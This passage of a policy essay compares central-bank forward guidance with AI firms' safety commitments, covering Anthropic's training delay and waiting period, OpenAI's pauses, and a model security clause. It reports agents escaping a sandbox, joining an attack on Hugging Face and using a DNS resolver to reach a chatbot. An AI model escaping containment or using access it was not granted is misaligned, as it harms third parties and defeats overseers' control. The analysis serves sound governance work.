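If economists expected 200,000 new jobs and the report showed 300,000, with a typical error of 50,000, the surprise was 2. The researchers also measured how much professional forecasters disagreed about interest rates three months ahead. The table compares each kind of guidance with periods without guidance.

| Guidance | How much bond yields moved on news | Disagreement among forecasters |
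|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, such as "an extended period" | No clear change | No clear change |
| A date up to 18 months away | More | No clear change |
| A date more than 18 months away | About three quarters less | About half as much |
| A condition | More than three quarters less | About a third less |

Distant dates and conditions therefore had similar effects on bond yields, but distant dates reduced disagreement more. Conditions probably left some disagreement because forecasters still had to predict when the economy would meet them.

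The effect of near dates is stranger, since a promise to hold rates steady made markets more sensitive to news. Ehrmann and colleagues explain it with a model in which investors learn from public news, from their own private information and from market prices, which reflect what other investors know. In the model, the effect of public news on bond prices is

φ = αn / (p/(1 − c) + n + b)

Here α measures how closely interest rates will follow the economy, so stronger guidance means a smaller α. The letters n, p and b are the precision of public news, private information and investors' earlier beliefs, and c is the weight investors give to market prices.

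A smaller α reduces φ directly. But it also gives investors less reason to act on their private information, so prices reveal less and c falls. That makes the denominator smaller and pushes φ back up. Suppose p is 1, n and b are 0.5, and investors can read market prices fairly accurately (a precision of 9 in the model). The results are:

| α | φ |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.067 |
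| 0.1 | 0.025 |

In this example, moderate guidance makes prices more sensitive to news, while strong guidance makes them much less sensitive. The model shows that this strange result is possible, but the researchers did not design it to estimate the size of the effect.

The evidence on dates is also thinner than the table suggests. Most of the data on distant dates come from the United States, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the date from that of the Federal Reserve's reputation. Dated guidance was in force for only 16 per cent of the news releases they studied, and guidance tied to conditions for 9 per cent. Campbell (2019), in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*, advises caution about the result for near dates. Central banks often revised their dates, usually to extend them, and the researchers had too few cases to test whether this made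 investors trust the dates less.

The study measures what investors believed, not whether a central bank kept its word. But people also need to believe a safety promise if it is meant to persuade competitors to slow down or customers to prepare. Vague, open-ended promises did badly on this measure, although the heads of central banks preferred them in a survey that Ehrmann and colleagues cite. Academic economists in the survey strongly preferred conditions, and both groups liked dates least.

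## Do combinations of a date and a trigger hold better?

Congress and the Federal Reserve replaced one form of promise with the other. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two commitments that combine them. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still rejected a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's abilities and show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each one.

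### A January date with a condition attached

Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pretraining can therefore start at

max(January, the day Anthropic is satisfied)

Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to security, monitoring and other safety work during the delay. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that staff have also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems and built tightly restricted computer clusters that should make its models harder to steal. These figures show real effort, but they don't establish how much is enough. If Anthropic declares itself satisfied in the first week of January,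 outsiders can check only the date and can't show that the condition is unmet.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of its commercial lead on one model while its researchers can keep improving their methods and make up most of the lost progress later.

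### What a waiting period would delay

The 14-day wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei describes it as an experiment. He wants a law that imposes a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and lets a government agency increase it substantially. The aim is to stop AI models from building successors that then build their own successors, without any human understanding or intervention.

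Lifland gives these median estimates of how much each measure would delay AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | The wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model |
| 14 days, at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research |

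The delays are so short because research continues during the wait, only with an older model. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster than the last one did. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14/1.2 days, or about 11.7, with the new one, so each wait costs about 2.3 days of progress. Six such models in a row would cost

6 × (14 − 14/1.2) = 14 days

On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would cause a 60-day delay. The numbers are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but the example shows why it matters which models the rule covers. If only two of the six count as advancing the frontier, the 14-day wait causes a delay of less than five days.

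Lifland calls the assumption about coverage generous. Amodei's proposed law applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it would probably achieve less than estimated in the table. The estimates are also medians from very wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and so has some reason to find smaller measures inadequate. The group still supports the waiting period, though it wants a longer one, and thinks even the 14-day version would be useful practice.

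### Did a published threshold cause the pauses?

OpenAI held back work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July thousands of OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests models, and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

| Date, 2026 | What the company held back | Stated cause | Did a published threshold cause it? |
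|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities | Yes |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both of the above | Partly |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | No |
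| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to meet a higher standard of safety | Apparently not |

The August case is the clearest success for a trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company decided one evening it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced the decision the next day and paused any Astra work that fell short of its stricter controls. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

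But the trigger stopped only part of the work, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then also rewriting the framework because models were reaching its highest thresholds.

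The September pause followed a new failure. An agent that was not supposed to have internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI promised to keep training paused until it had closed the gap and tested the system by attacking it again. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

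In November OpenAI cited this pause as evidence that cautious companies need shared rules, saying it had stopped training and testing "at a real competitive cost". The September reports support its account of what it stopped and why. It is plausible that OpenAI lost ground to competitors, but outsiders cannot check this. The pause also doesn't show that OpenAI's published thresholds would have stopped the work without the escape.

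An incident can serve as a trigger, and outsiders can sometimes observe one more easily than a capability. But a commitment tied to an incident takes effect only after a safeguard has failed. Such a failure did little harm when an agent sent questions to a chatbot, but it could do much more if a model copied itself to other computers.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure.

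Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

That criticism is too harsh, because a duty to prove safeguards before going further would be demanding if somebody independent enforced it. But OpenAI has proposed only the outline of a trigger, without a threshold, a date or a statement of who would decide whether it has been met. A limit defined relative to people could also loosen as AI improves, without anyone amending it. Suppose companies agree that AI may be at most 1.5 times as capable as a skilled person using the best available tools. If better AI tools raise that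 person's score from 100 to 120, the limit rises from 150 to 180.

Anthropic's waiting period ends after a fixed time even if nobody has shown that the model is safe, so it is a much weaker safeguard than the evolving limits would be if companies ever agreed on them. But an evaluator with access to the company's records could check whether Anthropic waited the 14 days. Amodei also wants the law to block models that pass certain thresholds without better safety and security, so the two companies are closer on this point than their announcements suggest.

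### How each combination fails

Suppose a company wants to avoid a costly duty. It has a 30 per cent chance of getting the date postponed and a separate 40 per cent chance that tests will miss the trigger. If the duty starts at the earlier of the two, the company must escape both:

0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent

If the duty starts at the later of the two, escaping either one is enough:

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58 per cent

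The earlier-of form is therefore the hardest to escape and the later-of form the easiest. Under the original law on digital television, stations could keep broadcasting in analogue past the 2006 date because too few households were ready. Anthropic's first RSP used the earlier-of form for its test intervals, so the compute rule still applied after the company lengthened the time limit.

A temporary restriction is stricter if it ends at the later of a date and a trigger rather than the earlier. Anthropic's delay lasts until January or until the company is satisfied, whichever comes later.

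The 12 per cent figure also depends on the two escapes being independent. A board that can amend its company's policy can delete the date and the trigger in a single edit, in which case the second condition adds no protection.

#### When a backstop becomes the plan

A backstop date can easily become the date everyone expects, even though it is meant as insurance. Managers plan hiring and budgets around it because the date is fixed and the trigger may never fire. Suppose a company needs a year to improve its security and sets a backstop of December 2028 for starting the work. If the trigger fires in January 2028, the company may have no staff ready, although it has broken no promise.

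EU lawmakers formally dropped the Commission's trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties and kept only its backstop date.

A smaller duty with an earlier deadline can counter this drift. California's regulator gave up such deadlines when it dropped the first two steps of its electric-car mandate. A company with a 2028 backstop could promise to show an evaluator a funded plan by mid-2027.

#### What a waiting period leaves out

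A company can avoid a waiting period by improving its models in small steps. If only gains of 10 per cent or more count as significant, five gains of 9 per cent each avoid the wait completely, although together they make the model

1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54

times as capable. The rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

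Anthropic's wait also applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Its staff could still use a new model for safety research during the 14 days, which is sensible, since Amodei wants more time for that work. But much of the work serves both purposes. Using a model to find errors in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable, and the company decides whether to count that as safety or capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research has the same problem.

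A wait may also add little to what a company already does. If Anthropic would have tested a new model for ten days anyway before giving it to its researchers, a 14-day wait delays their access by only four days.

#### Clocks that start with a company's own decision

Under the 2026 RSP, the 30-day period for completing a risk analysis starts when Anthropic itself determines that one is needed. Suppose staff begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes this determination on 10 April. An analysis completed on 10 May would meet the deadline, 70 days after staff began using the model. A later determination would move the deadline back further.

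A waiting period that begins when training ends is better, because a company's computer logs record that moment. But someone must still decide whether the model advances the frontier, and if that takes three weeks, a 14-day wait could end before anyone knows it applied.

OpenAI has a better rule for its own monitoring, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Making a pause the default when teams are still undecided at the deadline would also work for slower decisions, with days in place of minutes.

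### A model clause for a security upgrade

The following clause applies these lessons to an invented company that plans a security upgrade to isolate its strongest models, making it very hard for an intruder to steal the weights or for a model to reach the internet. The clause measures capability by time horizon, scaled so that the company's strongest model on 1 January 2027 scores 1. The company expects this score to double every three months and thinks the upgrade will be essential at 16.

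| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| What makes it due | Work starts when a monthly test cannot rule out that a model has reached 2, or on 1 May 2027, whichever comes first |
| What the company must do | Show a funded plan by 1 March 2027. Finish the upgrade within five months of starting work, including a 30-day test in which outside experts try to break it |
| Who judges | An outside evaluator runs the monthly tests, picks the experts and publishes each verdict within a week |
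| Who can amend it | The board, six months after publishing the proposed change and its reasons. No amendment can loosen a duty that has already started |
| What follows if the upgrade is missing | The company stops training and running any model that may have reached 8 until the upgrade passes |

The halt comes at 8, half the dangerous level of 16, because tests are a month apart. Even if capability doubled every month, a model just below 8 at one test would still be below 16 at the next.

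The company wants to finish the upgrade before the halt applies. It needs up to one month to detect the crossing and five months for the work. At the expected rate, capability doubles twice in those six months, so the lead-time formula puts the trigger at a quarter of 8, or 2. The company forecasts that a model will reach 2 on 1 April and that the tests will detect it by 1 May. The company sets the backstop for 1 May because that is the last day it can safely start the work.

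This is how the clause works if the forecast or the tests are wrong:

| What happens | Work starts | Upgrade due | A model really reaches 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every 3 months, as forecast | By 1 May 2027 | By 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 | Ready just in time |
| It doubles every 6 weeks | 1 March 2027, because of the trigger | 1 August 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | The company halts from 1 June to 1 August |
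| It doubles every 6 months | 1 May 2027, because of the backstop | 1 October 2027 | 1 July 2028 | Ready nine months early |
| It doubles every 3 months, but tests show only half the true capability | 1 May 2027, because of the backstop | 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 | Ready just in time |

The trigger helps if progress is unexpectedly fast and the backstop helps if the tests are poor, but neither is enough if both problems occur. If capability doubles every six weeks and the tests show only half of it, the work starts in April, but a model reaches the danger point of 16 around 1 July, just as the tests show 8. The company would then halt with no margin left. An evaluator who suspects the tests are weak should therefore treat a model as having crossed the line well before its measured score gets there.

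Five months is generous compared with the 39 days OpenAI needed in 2026. It discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. The agent that used the DNS resolver escaped 23 days after the restart, through a gap in the controls OpenAI had added to isolate its riskier work from the internet. The 30-day attack by outsiders is meant to find such gaps before the company relies on the upgrade, though no test can find all of them.

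The evaluator needs the same access as Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whose job is to check whether the company keeps its commitments and to report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The model clause goes further by having the evaluator's verdict start the duty and end the halt. At OpenAI, company leaders can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

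The notice period for amendments is six months, longer than the five months allowed for the work, so that the board cannot cancel the upgrade before it is due, even if it tries on the day the trigger fires. With six months' notice, Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 would have taken effect in November, long after the launch of Claude Opus 4. The notice rule must also cover changes to itself, or the board could delete the rule first and weaken the upgrade the next day.

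A long notice period also delays good corrections. If a safeguard turns out to be useless, the company might have to keep paying for it for months. The evaluator could be allowed to approve an urgent correction immediately, provided it published its reasons. Changes that make the clause stricter should need no notice.

The company could still break the clause openly. If a rival were about to overtake it, a two-month halt might seem worse than the bad publicity. To make the halt binding, a legislature could put the clause into law, or the company could sign a contract that requires it to pay a large sum for every day it runs the model without the upgrade. The evaluator's published verdicts would at least settle when the duty began and whether the company had met it.
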